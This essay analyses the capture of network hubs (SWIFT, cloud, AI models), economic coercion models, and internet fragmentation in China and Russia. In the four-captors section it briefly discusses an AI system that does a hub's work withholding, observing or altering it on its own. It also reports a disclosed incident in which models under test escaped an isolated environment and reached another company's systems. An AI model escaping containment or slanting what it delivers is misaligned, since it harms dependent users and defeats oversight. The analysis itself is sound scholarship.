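# Fragmentation and diversity as defenses against the capture of network hubs and widely used AI models

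## What is a hub, and how can one be captured?

A hub is a node that a large share of a network's other nodes depend on. Banks around the world send payment instructions through one messaging service, a few cloud companies run much of the web, and many firms build their products on AI models from a handful of developers. Whoever controls a hub has leverage over those who depend on it, because they lose something if they refuse a demand. Capturing a hub means gaining control of it, whether or not the captor built it.

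Fragmentation and diversification are the two main defenses against capture that do not rely on the captor's good will. Fragmentation means splitting a network into parts that exchange little with each other, while diversification means using several suppliers and keeping the network connected. Both have drawbacks, since most hubs grew by serving their users well.

### Why networks grow hubs

SWIFT, the messaging network behind most international payments, is an example of how this happens. For decades after the Second World War, the few banks that moved money across borders sent their instructions by telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. In the 1970s First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built a replacement called MARTI and hoped to sell it to other banks. Those banks worried about depending on a competitor's system, so a group of them in Europe and the United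 States built a cooperative one. SWIFT carried its first message in 1977 and linked about 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were sending over 6.5 billion messages a year through it. The banks had created a much larger hub than the one they were trying to avoid. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), who recount this history in *Weaponised interdependence*, call that outcome accidental.

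SWIFT grew mainly because of an economy of scale and a network effect. A secure messaging system is expensive to build but cheap to extend, so the cost per message falls as traffic grows. A bank also gains more from joining when the banks it deals with have already joined. Both effects made SWIFT more attractive as it grew. In 1997 the European Commission ruled that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open up its membership, which brought in still more institutions. By then a rival had to offer a better system and also persuade a large number of banks to move at about the same time.

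*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this kind of case. Banks in each country can combine a global payment service, which a dominant power controls, with a domestic one. The global service becomes more productive as banks anywhere use it more, while the domestic service improves only with domestic use. Joining the global system is therefore efficient, but every bank that shifts its business there leaves the domestic alternative smaller and worse. Because the same shift produces both the gains from a hub and the dependence on it, it is hard to keep the gains without the dependence.

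Not every market works this way. Farrell and Newman give oil as a counterexample because its market is diversified enough to have no single point of control. But a network meant to be decentralized can still become concentrated. Engineers designed the internet as a distributed network in which no node mattered more than another and traffic could be routed around a blockage. Yet 97 percent of intercontinental traffic came to run through roughly 300 undersea cables. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two of these cables near Egypt, and much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia went down.

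For AI, R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes a similar loop, in which users supply data, the data improves the service, and the better service draws more users. The parallel with payments is probably looser than that suggests, because a bank needs to be on the same network as other banks, while a person can get full value from a chatbot that none of their friends use. Scale and switching costs look like stronger forces in AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, and businesses that have built on one company's model commonly complain about switching costs.

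### Withholding, observing and altering

Businesses build hubs to save money, and states then find other uses for them. Farrell and Newman's name for this is weaponized interdependence: a state with authority over a hub turns other countries' reliance on it into a means of coercion. They describe two forms. In the chokepoint effect, the state cuts an adversary off from the hub or penalizes its use, which is withholding. In the panopticon effect, the state collects the information that passes through the hub, which is observing. (The Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which one watcher could see everybody.)

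Governments have used SWIFT both to collect information and to deny access. In 1992 an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering asked for access to its records. SWIFT refused, saying it was a carrier like a telephone company. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas, which SWIFT could hardly resist because it kept a mirror copy of its records in Virginia. For years afterwards it secretly supplied data for tracing terrorist money. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, barred SWIFT from serving sanctioned Iranian banks. Iran made its return to the network a priority in the nuclear negotiations, and the final deal included it. Iran was also under other sanctions, so it is hard to say how much the cut-off contributed to its concessions.

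Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit a hub on its territory only if it has suitable laws and agencies. They test this by comparing SWIFT with the internet. American intelligence agencies collected enormous amounts of data from technology companies, internet exchange points and the landing stations of undersea cables. But the United States largely refrained from cutting other countries off, because it had few legal tools for making the companies do so and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests. In a later Foreign Affairs article, *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman write that other powers are now using such methods against the United States.

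In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) apply the same template to frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The hub here is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. In June 2026, an American licensing order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski interpret the order as the closing of a chokepoint.

Farrell and Newman's scheme covers only those two effects, but a captor can also alter what the hub delivers. Computer security has long recognized this third use. The US federal standard FIPS 199, quoted by the archival research project InterPARES Trust, covers availability, confidentiality and integrity. Withholding is a loss of availability, observing is a loss of confidentiality, and altering is a loss of integrity, which the standard defines as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction."

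States have altered hubs before. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of GPS, its satellite navigation system. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the mere possibility of denial was enough to make Europe fund Galileo, Russia revive GLONASS and China build BeiDou, at a total cost of tens of billions of dollars.

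With software and AI, altering matters more, because one change at the source can reach every user. Developers already train models to refuse some requests, such as instructions for making a bomb. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the same techniques could make a model withhold historical facts or slant its answers to shift opinion. Changes can also vary between users. After the June order, Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) raised the possibility that different countries would receive different versions of the same American system.

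Altering is also harder to notice. A bank that loses its connection to SWIFT knows at once, and the sender and receiver of a falsified payment should discover it when they compare their books. Someone who gets a subtly slanted answer from a chatbot usually has nothing to compare it with.

### Four possible captors

The owner of a hub can control who uses it, and on what terms, without a break-in or a court order. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a technology company can decide who gets scarce capacity, set the licensing terms, control the technical interfaces, or stop supporting a particular customer or country. *Digital Disintegration*, an essay on the splintering of the digital economy, describes states' restrictions on chip exports and bans on foreign platforms as reactions to this private power.

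The host state is the government with jurisdiction over the hub. It uses export limits, sanctions, investment screening and control of access to cloud computing. The owner and the host state often want different things. SWIFT, for example, refused government demands in 1992 but gave in a decade later. Buying from three suppliers with different owners gives some protection against each owner, but if all three are in one country, its government still has power over them all.

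An intruder has to break into a hub to capture it. On March 24, 2026, an intruder published two altered versions of LiteLLM, a popular gateway, on PyPI, the public library of Python code from which developers download it. A gateway is software that passes a user's requests to one of several AI models. The altered versions contained code that could steal secrets, such as passwords, from the machines that ran it, so the intruder altered the software in order to observe what was on those machines. Accounts differ on how long this lasted. A British health-service alert, *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), puts the first upload at 10:39 and the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours later. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. The company released a clean version through a rebuilt publishing process on March 30, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

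The remaining candidate is an AI system that does the hub's work itself. If one model writes the code or screens the job applications for a large share of an economy, it can withhold, observe or alter that work without an order from its owner and without breaking in. Capture in this sense requires that the system's own behavior, and no longer its operator's decisions, determines what users get, which can happen without malice or even a plan.

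Nobody has documented a case of this on the scale of SWIFT. The nearest evidence is a containment failure that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models under test got out of an environment it believed to be isolated and reached the production systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski object to headlines that said the models had gone rogue. They argue that the models did what their instructions called for, and that the fault lay with the people who had reduced the safeguards and not isolated the test properly. That is a fair point about blame, but the effect on anyone who depends on such a system is the same whether the cause is a badly bounded instruction or something more like a goal of the model's own. These models were not serving as anyone's hub at the time, so the episode is evidence about what AI systems can get into, and only indirectly about capture.

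### Fragmentation, diversification and redundancy

People often confuse these three. To see the difference, suppose ten bakeries buy all their flour from one mill. The miller can refuse to sell, use each bakery's orders to work out how it is doing, or adulterate the flour.

The miller might add redundancy by installing a second, identical set of machines. A broken gear would then no longer stop bread production, but the same person could still turn away all ten bakeries, and any design fault would be in both sets.

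Now suppose two more mills open under separate owners and the bakeries diversify, each keeping an account with at least two mills. A miller who refuses to sell now mostly loses customers, provided the other mills have flour to spare. Diversification helps less against adulteration, because a bakery that buys half its flour from a bad mill still bakes some bad bread, although it can now compare that flour with another mill's.

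Or the town could try fragmentation, closing its bridge so that each bank has five bakeries and one mill. Whoever captures one mill then reaches five bakeries instead of ten, but those five have no other mill to buy from. Their flour probably costs more, since each mill operates at a smaller scale. Closing the bridge therefore limits how many bakeries a single captor can hurt, but doesn't reduce the harm to each of them.

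Having several sources for something critical protects a country only if it can switch between them when it needs to. Replacing one company's chip with another's can mean rewriting software and retraining engineers, and a buyer under pressure may not have the time. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that if a country has several channels, nobody who controls one of them holds a chokepoint. The paper does acknowledge that diversifying means giving up the efficiency of concentration and paying for duplicate capacity.

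Clayton and colleagues found that countries can easily overdo their defenses against coercion. In their basic model, each country, acting alone, cuts itself off completely from the dominant power's payment system, and all of them end up worse off than in a world with neither coercion nor defenses. They also conclude that governments can gain a good deal of security with little fragmentation if they concentrate on the inputs where dependence is most extreme.

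### The layers of AI supply

AI reaches its users through several layers, and each can have its own hubs. The bottom layer is chips. Nvidia designs them, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML supplies the lithography machines that print the circuits. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, the chip layer relies on single suppliers for lithography and design software. In the next layer, cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use it to train and run models, and vendors, often the developers themselves, sell access to the models. A gateway may sit between the models and the application, the product a person opens.

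In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) reconstructed this network from more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were the most central organizations. The part of the network that concerns models included 1,204 companies, but the ties were as concentrated as if about 28 companies shared them equally. For chips and computing, the figures were 740 and about 18. These numbers describe publicly reported relationships, not market shares, and coverage is best near the 36 large model providers where the search started. The researchers expect a revenue-based measure to show more concentration.

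Their records also show how a buyer can depend on a company it does not deal with directly. In one, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a license from Microsoft. A firm that spreads its requests over models from three vendors can have the same kind of dependence, because all three may run on Nvidia's chips. If the requests all pass through one gateway, an intruder there can reach every one of them.

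## How much leverage does a supplier lose when alternatives exist?

Customers give in to a supplier's demands only while doing so harms them less than losing the supplier would. A second supplier makes that loss less harmful, so the first can demand less. Clayton and colleagues, whose model of payment systems came up earlier, have tried to estimate how much less. They found that most of a supplier's leverage comes from being close to a monopoly, so even a small competitor can remove a lot of it, out of proportion to the market share it takes.

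Economists have studied how concentrated trade gives power since at least 1945, when Albert Hirschman published *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, about how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbors. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) explain in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that Hirschman accepted that both sides gain from trade but pointed out that one side may need it far more. He also devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade was. In its modern form, it adds up the squares of the partners' shares, so a country with one partner scores 1 and a country with ten equal partners scores 0.1. Competition regulators now apply it to industries as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

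### What a target will put up with

Suppose a bank earns 100 a year using a dominant foreign payment service and would earn 70 using a domestic one. The country that controls the foreign service demands something that costs the bank 25 a year, such as dropping a profitable client. The bank complies, because 75 is better than 70. If the demand cost 35, it would refuse.

Economists call this a participation constraint. The target complies as long as V − T ≥ V°, where V is what it earns with access, T is the cost of complying and V° is what it earns when shut out. The most anyone can extract from it is V − V°, which is 30 for this bank. In Macro Musings' *Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger on Geoeconomics and its Policy Implications*, a podcast interview, Maggiori stressed that foreign pressure differs from domestic law in this way. A government can legislate for its own firms, but a foreign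 firm can walk away if a demand is too costly.

A supplier can widen the gap between what its deal is worth to the target and what the target's fallback is worth (V°) by bundling. China's Belt and Road Initiative offers developing countries loans, infrastructure and manufactured goods as a package, so a government that defaults on a loan risks losing the rest as well. The supplier can also make the fallback worse. China may gain by selling its exports for less than an ordinary profit-seeker would, because cheap imports discourage other countries from building their own factories. If the supplier is going to take the whole gap anyway, the target ends up with V° whatever happens, so it can help itself only by raising V°.

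The effect of a threat also depends on whether it is made to firms or to their government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses the example of American pressure on a small European country to give up network equipment from Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer. A firm deciding whether to drop the equipment considers only its own costs. But the equipment is more useful when more firms use it, so each departure makes it less attractive to the remaining firms and leaves them less able to resist when they are threatened. A government would take that into account, which gives the United States a reason to press firms one at a time. The United States has a reason to press the government instead when the firms it can hurt are not the ones using Huawei equipment.

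### The price of being cut off

The strongest threats are hard to observe because targets that comply are never punished. Clayton and colleagues therefore estimate leverage from what countries buy and whom they buy it from.

Take a country that buys financial services from several foreign suppliers, one of which has a share ω of that spending. If this supplier withdraws, the others are still there, but they are imperfect replacements, so the country has to pay more to get the same benefit. One can express this as a rise in the price of the whole basket of foreign services. How large a rise depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which buyers shift between two suppliers' products when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is constant, the price of the basket rises by the factor

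(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

The fraction inside the brackets depends on how much supply remains. A supplier with 90 percent of the market leaves a tenth of it behind, while a supplier with 99 percent leaves only a hundredth. The exponent magnifies the effect when products are hard to replace (σ close to 1) and dampens it when they are easy to replace. Clayton and colleagues set σ at 1.78 for finance and at 6 for goods and all other services, which gives these factors:

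| Share of foreign supply withdrawn | Finance (σ = 1.78) | Goods and other services (σ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 366 | 2.51 |
| 95% | 47 | 1.82 |
| 90% | 19 | 1.58 |
| 80% | 7.9 | 1.38 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.15 |

Hirschman's index would give a country the same score whether a supplier with an 80 percent share sold it banking or furniture. The formula distinguishes the two cases, but it relies on σ, which economists find notoriously hard to estimate. The value for finance is a weighted average of earlier estimates for financial services (1.6) and insurance (2.2). For a supplier with a 90 percent share, the first estimate would give a factor of 46 and the second a factor of about 7, so the steepness of the curve near monopoly is more reliable than any single value on it.

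Making suppliers easier to swap can therefore reduce their leverage as much as adding new ones. If σ for finance were 3, a supplier with 90 percent of the market could raise the price of the basket only about threefold, which is not much more than a supplier with 50 percent can raise it when σ is 1.78.

The nineteenfold price rise applies to only one part of what a country buys, so the total loss also depends on how much the country spends on that part and how well domestic suppliers can fill in. The average country in the 2019 data spent 5 percent of its budget on finance, and 17 percent of that went abroad. The American coalition, which is Clayton and colleagues' term for the United States and its allies in Europe and the Asia-Pacific, supplied 78 percent of the finance bought abroad.

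The formula implies that if the whole coalition withdrew, foreign finance would cost this average country about seven times as much. Most of the country's finance is domestic, so its overall financial costs would rise by about 43 percent and its total costs by about 1.8 percent. In the model, a 1 percent rise in costs reduces profits by about 4 percent, so profits would fall by about 7 percent.

The same calculation for goods and other services gives a loss of about 10 percent. Foreign finance therefore accounts for about two fifths of the coalition's leverage, although it is less than 1 percent of the average country's spending. These are losses of profits, which in a simple version of the model make up a fifth of national income, so the loss of income would be much smaller.

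The result for finance depends heavily on the assumption that domestic banks are poor substitutes for foreign ones. If domestic banks could replace foreign suppliers as easily as foreign suppliers can replace each other, the 7 percent figure would fall below 4 percent. The benchmark also breaks down when one supplier provides 100 percent of foreign finance, because it implies that the supplier could inflict an unlimited loss. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a more realistic model.

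In their country estimates, the loss depends heavily on whether suppliers act together. The United States could cost Hungarian firms only about 1 percent of their profits by withdrawing its own exports. If the coalition joined in, the loss would be about 31 percent (37 log points, the unit in the paper's tables), because Hungary trades heavily with its neighbors in the euro area. For Turkey, the figures are about 1 percent and 10 percent. Suppliers that would obey the same government count as one here, because the formula uses their combined share.

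China's leverage over Vietnamese firms comes almost entirely from goods rather than finance, and could cost them between 6 and 7 percent of their profits.

The estimates treat very broad sectors as single products, which probably hides some chokepoints. China's hold on rare earths isn't visible in the total for goods, and international payments are likely to be more concentrated than finance as a whole. The estimates also leave out indirect dependence, such as the Chinese parts in goods that Vietnam sells to the United States. Clayton and colleagues used 2019 data to avoid the disruption of the pandemic, and found broadly similar patterns for 2015 and 2022.

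### What a small alternative is worth

Suppose one supplier provides 99 percent of the average country's foreign finance. By withdrawing, it could cut the country's profits by about 23 percent. If a competitor grows until the first supplier's share is 90 percent, the threatened loss falls to about 11 percent, so the supplier loses more than half of its leverage.

The competitor gains very little of the leverage that the large supplier loses. With a 10 percent share, it could threaten a loss of only about half a percent, because a country it cut off could still turn to the large supplier. Clayton and colleagues describe this by saying that power is not additive. A country can therefore escape most of one supplier's pressure without becoming exposed to another's, provided the two don't act together.

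Further competition helps less. When the supplier's share falls from 90 percent to 80 percent, the threatened loss falls by about a third, from about 11 percent to 7 percent. Clayton and colleagues call this an "enormous loss of power", which describes the change in the price of foreign finance (19 times as high at 90 percent, 7.9 times at 80 percent) better than the change in the total loss. They make a safer claim in their magazine article, that a Chinese alternative to Western finance would do most of its damage to American leverage while growing from 1 percent of the market to 10 percent.

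A medium-sized country can refuse American demands if an alternative makes the consequences bearable, even if that alternative couldn't replace the dollar everywhere. American officials often take comfort in the small size of China's financial services. They are right about the economic weight of those services, but market share can understate how much an alternative reduces a supplier's leverage.

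The result also suggests diversifying away from the coalition's finance first. In a simplified version of the model, using average shares for 2019, moving a dollar of spending away from the coalition's finance reduces its leverage about 13 times as much as moving a dollar away from its goods. Most industries are not worth defending, according to the magazine article, either because no foreign power controls enough of the supply or because buyers can easily find substitutes. Western managers already follow a similar rule, "China + 1", by keeping at least one supplier outside China.

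How much a 10 percent alternative would help depends on its spare capacity. Clayton and colleagues assume that the target is small and can buy as much as it wants from the remaining suppliers at unchanged prices. That seems reasonable if one medium-sized country loses access. If a dominant supplier cut off a dozen countries at once, they would all turn to the same small alternative, which might not be able to serve them all.

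The calculation also assumes that firms have time to rearrange their purchases, though not enough to build a new financial system. The damage could be much worse in the first days after a cut-off, so a country has to build its alternative, and probably use it, before the threat arises.

The participation constraint also applies only when the target hears a demand and can refuse it, as when a supplier threatens to withhold service. A supplier that secretly reads its customers' messages, or changes what it delivers to them, does not need their consent. Alternatives limit this conduct only in that customers may leave if they find out.

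### Russia's preparations

Russia provides a rough test of the theory. After the sanctions that followed its seizure of Crimea in 2014, it developed SPFS, a domestic messaging system for banks, and connected to Chinese systems. In the data that Clayton and colleagues prefer, the American coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93 percent before 2014 to about 84 percent later. Russia also spent a smaller part of its financial budget abroad. The researchers estimate that the two changes together roughly halved the coalition's financial leverage over Russia.

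By the formula, the fall in the coalition's share would have reduced its leverage by only about a third. The rest of the reduction came from Russia buying less from abroad overall. Russia was therefore protected partly by diversifying and partly by moving toward fragmentation, which has its own drawbacks.

The data behind this are poor. One alternative dataset shows the coalition's share staying almost flat. Russia's own reports show it dropping to zero, probably because entries are missing, and both Russia and China have reasons to hide their financial dealings with each other. The paper's appendix calls the evidence "not conclusive", but the magazine article presents the loss of leverage as established and uses it to help explain why the financial sanctions imposed after the 2022 invasion had a somewhat muted effect. The more cautious view seems better justified, especially since Russia's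 income from energy exports could also explain much of its resilience.

### Why countries overdo their defenses

In the basic model, governments cut themselves off from the foreign service completely, even though building a small alternative would remove much of the supplier's leverage. They do this because they expect to lose all the gains from using the service.

In the earlier example, a bank earns 100 with the foreign payment service and 70 without it. Suppose the domestic service would improve enough for each bank to earn 80 if every bank in the country relied on it. A government that allows the foreign service knows that the dominant power will demand the whole difference of 30, leaving its banks with 70. Banning the service is the better choice because the banks then earn 80, although they could have earned 100 with the foreign service if there were no coercion.

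Each ban pulls banks out of the global service, which makes it less useful to the remaining countries and gives them less reason to stay. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". No government counts the harm its exit does to the others, so each protects itself more than would be good for all of them together. In the example, every country ends up with 80, and the dominant power collects nothing because it has nobody left to coerce.

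A complete break is an extreme result that depends on assuming the dominant power takes everything it can. In their more general model, Clayton and colleagues find only a tendency to move away from whatever the dominant power controls. They also find that a government's best defense is to do nothing if wider use would not improve the domestic alternative and the government cannot influence world prices. It then has no way to improve its firms' fallback, so it should let them choose their own suppliers. The argument for subsidizing an alternative therefore depends on the alternative getting better as more people use it.

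The IMF and others have used different methods to study how much countries lose by overdoing their defenses. Clayton and colleagues do not estimate this loss.

### When a dominant power gains by holding back

A dominant power that drives its customers away can do better by promising to take less. Suppose it commits in advance to taking only 10 of the bank's 100. The bank keeps 90, which is more than the 80 it could earn under a ban, so its government lets the bank stay. The dominant power now gets 10 instead of nothing.

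Clayton and colleagues prove a version of this for the basic model. If the global service is good enough compared with the domestic ones, the dominant power can make both itself and the other countries better off than under unrestrained coercion by promising to take only a small enough fraction of customers' earnings. They use this result to reinterpret the international institutions founded after the Second World War. Economists usually think bodies such as the IMF and the World Trade Organization serve the common good. Clayton and colleagues argue that they also serve the United States, because rules that limit its behavior persuade other countries to keep depending on it.

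The promise works only if other countries believe it. Once they have let their own alternatives decline, the dominant power is free to demand the whole gap again, but the model assumes that it keeps its word. Clayton and colleagues suggest that trust in such promises has weakened in recent years. They argue that China under President Xi and the United States under President Trump have used economic threats on a much larger scale than their predecessors, and that other countries have responded by reconsidering how much they want to depend on either.

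But the model has only one dominant power, while those countries face two. A second power could strengthen their position by giving them an alternative, or weaken it if each power made access to its own network conditional on staying out of the other's, as the United States has tried to do with Huawei. Clayton and colleagues leave the contest between rival powers to future research.

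## What is the splinternet, and whom has it protected?

A splinternet is an internet that states or companies have divided so that users in different parts cannot reach the same things. People now use the word mostly as a warning, but it began as the name for a proposal. Clyde Wayne Crews, a researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, wrote about "splinternets" for Forbes in 2001, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Do You Want a New Internet?*. In an essay on the Cato Institute's website, Crews argued that the internet attracted so much regulation because nobody owned it. He proposed building several private networks, each with its own rules on privacy and content that its owner would be bound by contract to honor. Hospitals and banks could keep confidential records off the public internet, and parents could pick a network without pornography. Crews thought most of the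 hardware already existed and the hard part would be getting enough people to join.

Crews's plan was closer to diversification than to fragmentation, because users would choose their networks and could belong to several. Later writers used "splinternet" to mean an internet divided by governments, whose residents have no say in which part they are on. Lemley (2021), in *The Splinternet*, urged readers to resist an internet controlled by national governments. Dano (2022), in *Preparing for the splinternet*, recounts that after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, 41 digital rights groups warned that a splinternet could hurt people organizing against the war or reporting on events in Russia.

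### What counts as fragmentation

*Internet Fragmentation* (Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter, 2016), a white paper for the World Economic Forum, sorts internet fragmentation by its source. It defines technical fragmentation as conditions in the infrastructure that stop systems from exchanging data fully and consistently, such as the coexistence of two incompatible address formats. Governmental fragmentation consists of policies that constrain or prevent some uses of the internet, such as filtering and rules on where companies must store data. Commercial fragmentation consists of business practices that do the same, such as showing a film only to viewers in certain countries.

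The white paper lists 28 examples of fragmentation, including office firewalls and hotel Wi-Fi, so fragmentation in this sense can be common and harmless. Drake and colleagues therefore ask whether each example is deliberate, how deep it goes, and whether its effects are good or bad.

Milton Mueller, in *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think*, objects to the word "fragmentation". The internet has always been a collection of separately run networks, each free to refuse traffic from any other. A common set of technical rules, the internet protocols, unites them, and Mueller argues that no country has managed to break away from these rules because the benefits of compatibility are too great. Mueller calls most of what people describe as fragmentation "alignment", meaning that states try to make a global network fit their borders. Mueller finds this in democracies as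 well as in authoritarian countries, and thinks it destroys much of the internet's value.

The dispute is partly about words, but Mueller's point has a practical consequence. If both sides of a border still use the same protocols, a government can open or close the border by changing its filters, and determined users can often get through. Whether such a border protects anyone from a foreign hub depends on what it separates, which may be names and routing (the directory that turns a site's name into a numerical address, and the paths that traffic takes), the services people use, or the places where companies keep data.

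### China's filters and domestic platforms

China has mainly separated services and data. Its networks use the same protocols and addresses as the rest of the world, but traffic to and from other countries passes through a small number of gateways run by state-owned carriers. The filtering system at these gateways, known as the Great Firewall, can block a site by returning a false address when someone looks the site up, discarding traffic to its real address, or reading the site's name as a connection opens and sending a forged signal that ends the connection.

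Google's search engine, YouTube, Facebook and many other foreign services are unavailable in China without special software. Domestic companies such as Baidu and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, provide replacements. A cybersecurity law that took effect in 2017 also requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal data inside the country.

As a result, Google and Facebook have little to withhold from most people in China, and American agencies cannot learn much about them by demanding records from either company. The Chinese government has gained the power these companies lost to withhold, observe and alter information. FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026), a policy brief from a group of economic research institutes, describes how the government monitors and influences what people do online through censorship, regulation and the cooperation of domestic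 companies. The brief cites 2013 research that found Chinese censors left much criticism online but removed posts that might lead people to act together.

China's separate services protected Huawei's home market when the company lost Google's apps, but they could not replace the advanced chips it lost later. In 2019, American restrictions forced Google to stop providing its apps and services for new Huawei phones. Sales suffered in Europe, where buyers expected Google's app store and maps. In China, phones had long come with domestic replacements, and Huawei's sales there grew that year. But in 2020 the United States cut the company off from advanced chips, and its phone business then shrank in China too.

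### Russia's sovereign internet law

Russia's internet started out more open. Until recently, Russians could use many Western platforms, and internet providers did most of the blocking themselves, as FREE Network describes. The government then brought data, names and traffic under national control in stages.

Since 2015, Russian law has required any service that handles Russians' personal data to keep it on servers in Russia. The "sovereign internet" law of 2019 put the country's network infrastructure under the central control of Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator. Under the same law, Russia created its own version of the domain name system, with copies of the root servers at the top of the global directory of names. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Reveal the Cost of Russia's "Sovereign Internet" Campaign* (2026), Russia's Security Council had long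 regarded American-based control of the root as a threat. With its own copies, Russia could keep domestic names working even if someone abroad removed them from the global directory.

The 2019 law made telecom operators install equipment that lets Roskomnadzor inspect and filter traffic on their networks. The regulator can now block or slow a service, or cut a region off from foreign sites, without relying on each provider to carry out the order.

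The law also calls for drills at least once a year to test whether the Russian network can work in isolation. Authorities had held at least three by late 2024, according to the independent news site Meduza (2024). That December, Roskomnadzor cut off access to foreign sites in Dagestan, a republic in the North Caucasus, for nearly 24 hours, according to The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test 'sovereign internet'*. People in neighboring Chechnya and Ingushetia also had trouble. Tom's Guide's *Russia disrupts internet connection across several regions* reported that the regulator said it was checking that "key replacement infrastructure" would work if someone deliberately disconnected Russia.

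TechSpot noted that even some services of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, failed during the test. They may have depended on something abroad, or the filters may have blocked them by mistake. A larger disruption followed on January 14 and 15, 2025. Global Voices' *Shutting down the net* (2025) described it as another demonstration of the power to shut down the internet but noted that Russia had not yet carried out a full separation.

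### Russia's restrictions in late 2026

Russians now experience state control of the internet mostly as blocked services and mobile internet shutdowns. Russia blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter within weeks of the 2022 invasion. It later restricted parts of WhatsApp and Telegram, along with many virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around blocks. Since 2025 it has also used a whitelist of approved services that keep working when the authorities restrict mobile internet. The whitelist covers government sites, Russian social networks, banks and online marketplaces, according to *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits* (Antoniuk, 2026).

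By November 2026 the list had more than 900 services. The digital development minister said it was close to the limit of what telecom operators could technically support, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026).

The restrictions are common, but the exact national figure is uncertain. CNews' *Вместо миллиарда сайтов доступны несколько десятков* (2026) reports that more than 60 percent of mobile internet sessions in Russia faced some restriction in the first half of 2026. Dexter's *Свободный мобильный интернет «умирает»?* (2026), which seems to cover the same analysis, gives a narrower result, that only a third of mobile internet use in central Russia was free of restrictions in July.

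*Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) reports that Amnezia, a VPN provider, recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions between September 15 and October 20. Amnezia has a commercial interest in the subject, but its account is detailed. Mobile service suffers most, while wired connections often keep working. Outages can last from a few hours to three days. Officials say the restrictions protect public safety. One resident told Pedler that the restrictions now usually begin soon after a drone alert and sometimes continue after the all-clear.

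The government also announced limits on mobile internet in central Moscow for October 27 to 29, during two international summits. On November 23, people in Moscow and St. Petersburg reported problems with both mobile and home internet, according to Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026). Nobody had established the cause at the time, so the problems may have come from an ordinary fault.

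The authorities have also been closing ways around the blocks. About 500,000 people in Russia had used foreign SIM cards to reach blocked sites, but the cards stopped giving access to them in July, according to ComNews' *Стоп, сигнал* (2026). Some services, including some foreign AI models, exclude Russian users themselves, and the cards still work for these.

### Who gained protection

Keeping data and services in Russia did reduce one risk, that foreign suppliers would cut off service. After the invasion of Ukraine, Microsoft, Amazon and Google limited their cloud business with Russian companies, and a Yandex data center in Finland lost its power supply. A company with its servers in Russia avoided both problems.

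Yet the Russian government had caused some of the trouble itself. When Roskomnadzor tried and failed to block Telegram a few years earlier, it blocked millions of IP addresses belonging to Amazon and other foreign cloud companies, which knocked many Russian sites offline. It then urged companies more strongly to use Russian hosts, and later blocked some foreign cloud services directly. Domestic hosting therefore protected companies from their own regulator as well as from foreign suppliers.

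Concentrating services inside Russia also created new targets. By mid-October 2026, Ukrainian drones had hit Yandex data centers in three regions and one belonging to Sberbank, a state-owned bank. Almost half of Yandex's infrastructure went down, which caused problems for dozens of large companies. Yandex had only six known data centers, and two of the ones attacked housed all three of its supercomputers. Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers caused less disruption, temporarily cutting off about 100,000 households. The Carnegie Endowment attributes this partly to Ukraine's decision to move important servers and data abroad after the invasion.

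That explanation is plausible, but the attacks were not equivalent. Yandex is a very large company. A country could keep all its data at home and still spread it across many more sites and owners. Russia's law stops companies from relying entirely on servers abroad, but it does not require them to depend on Yandex. The whitelist made that dependence worse. A man who travels around Russia for work told Pedler that after the attacks he couldn't order groceries, call a taxi or use a navigation app, because Yandex's competitors weren't on the list.

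Russia's network also appears to have become more robust. A measure of how much it depends on its largest operator fell to 4.7 percent in 2026, the best result in a decade, according to Sostav's *Устойчивость Рунета достигла максимума за десятилетие* (2026). Still, CNews' *Рунет пережил тотальный сбой. Причиной были неполадки в «Ростелекоме»* (2026) reports that a fault at Rostelecom, a large state-controlled operator, briefly disrupted major Russian sites and banking apps that August. The measure concerns the loss of an operator, so it indicates little about the loss of a data center and nothing about an order from Roskomnadzor, which can reach all the operators at once.

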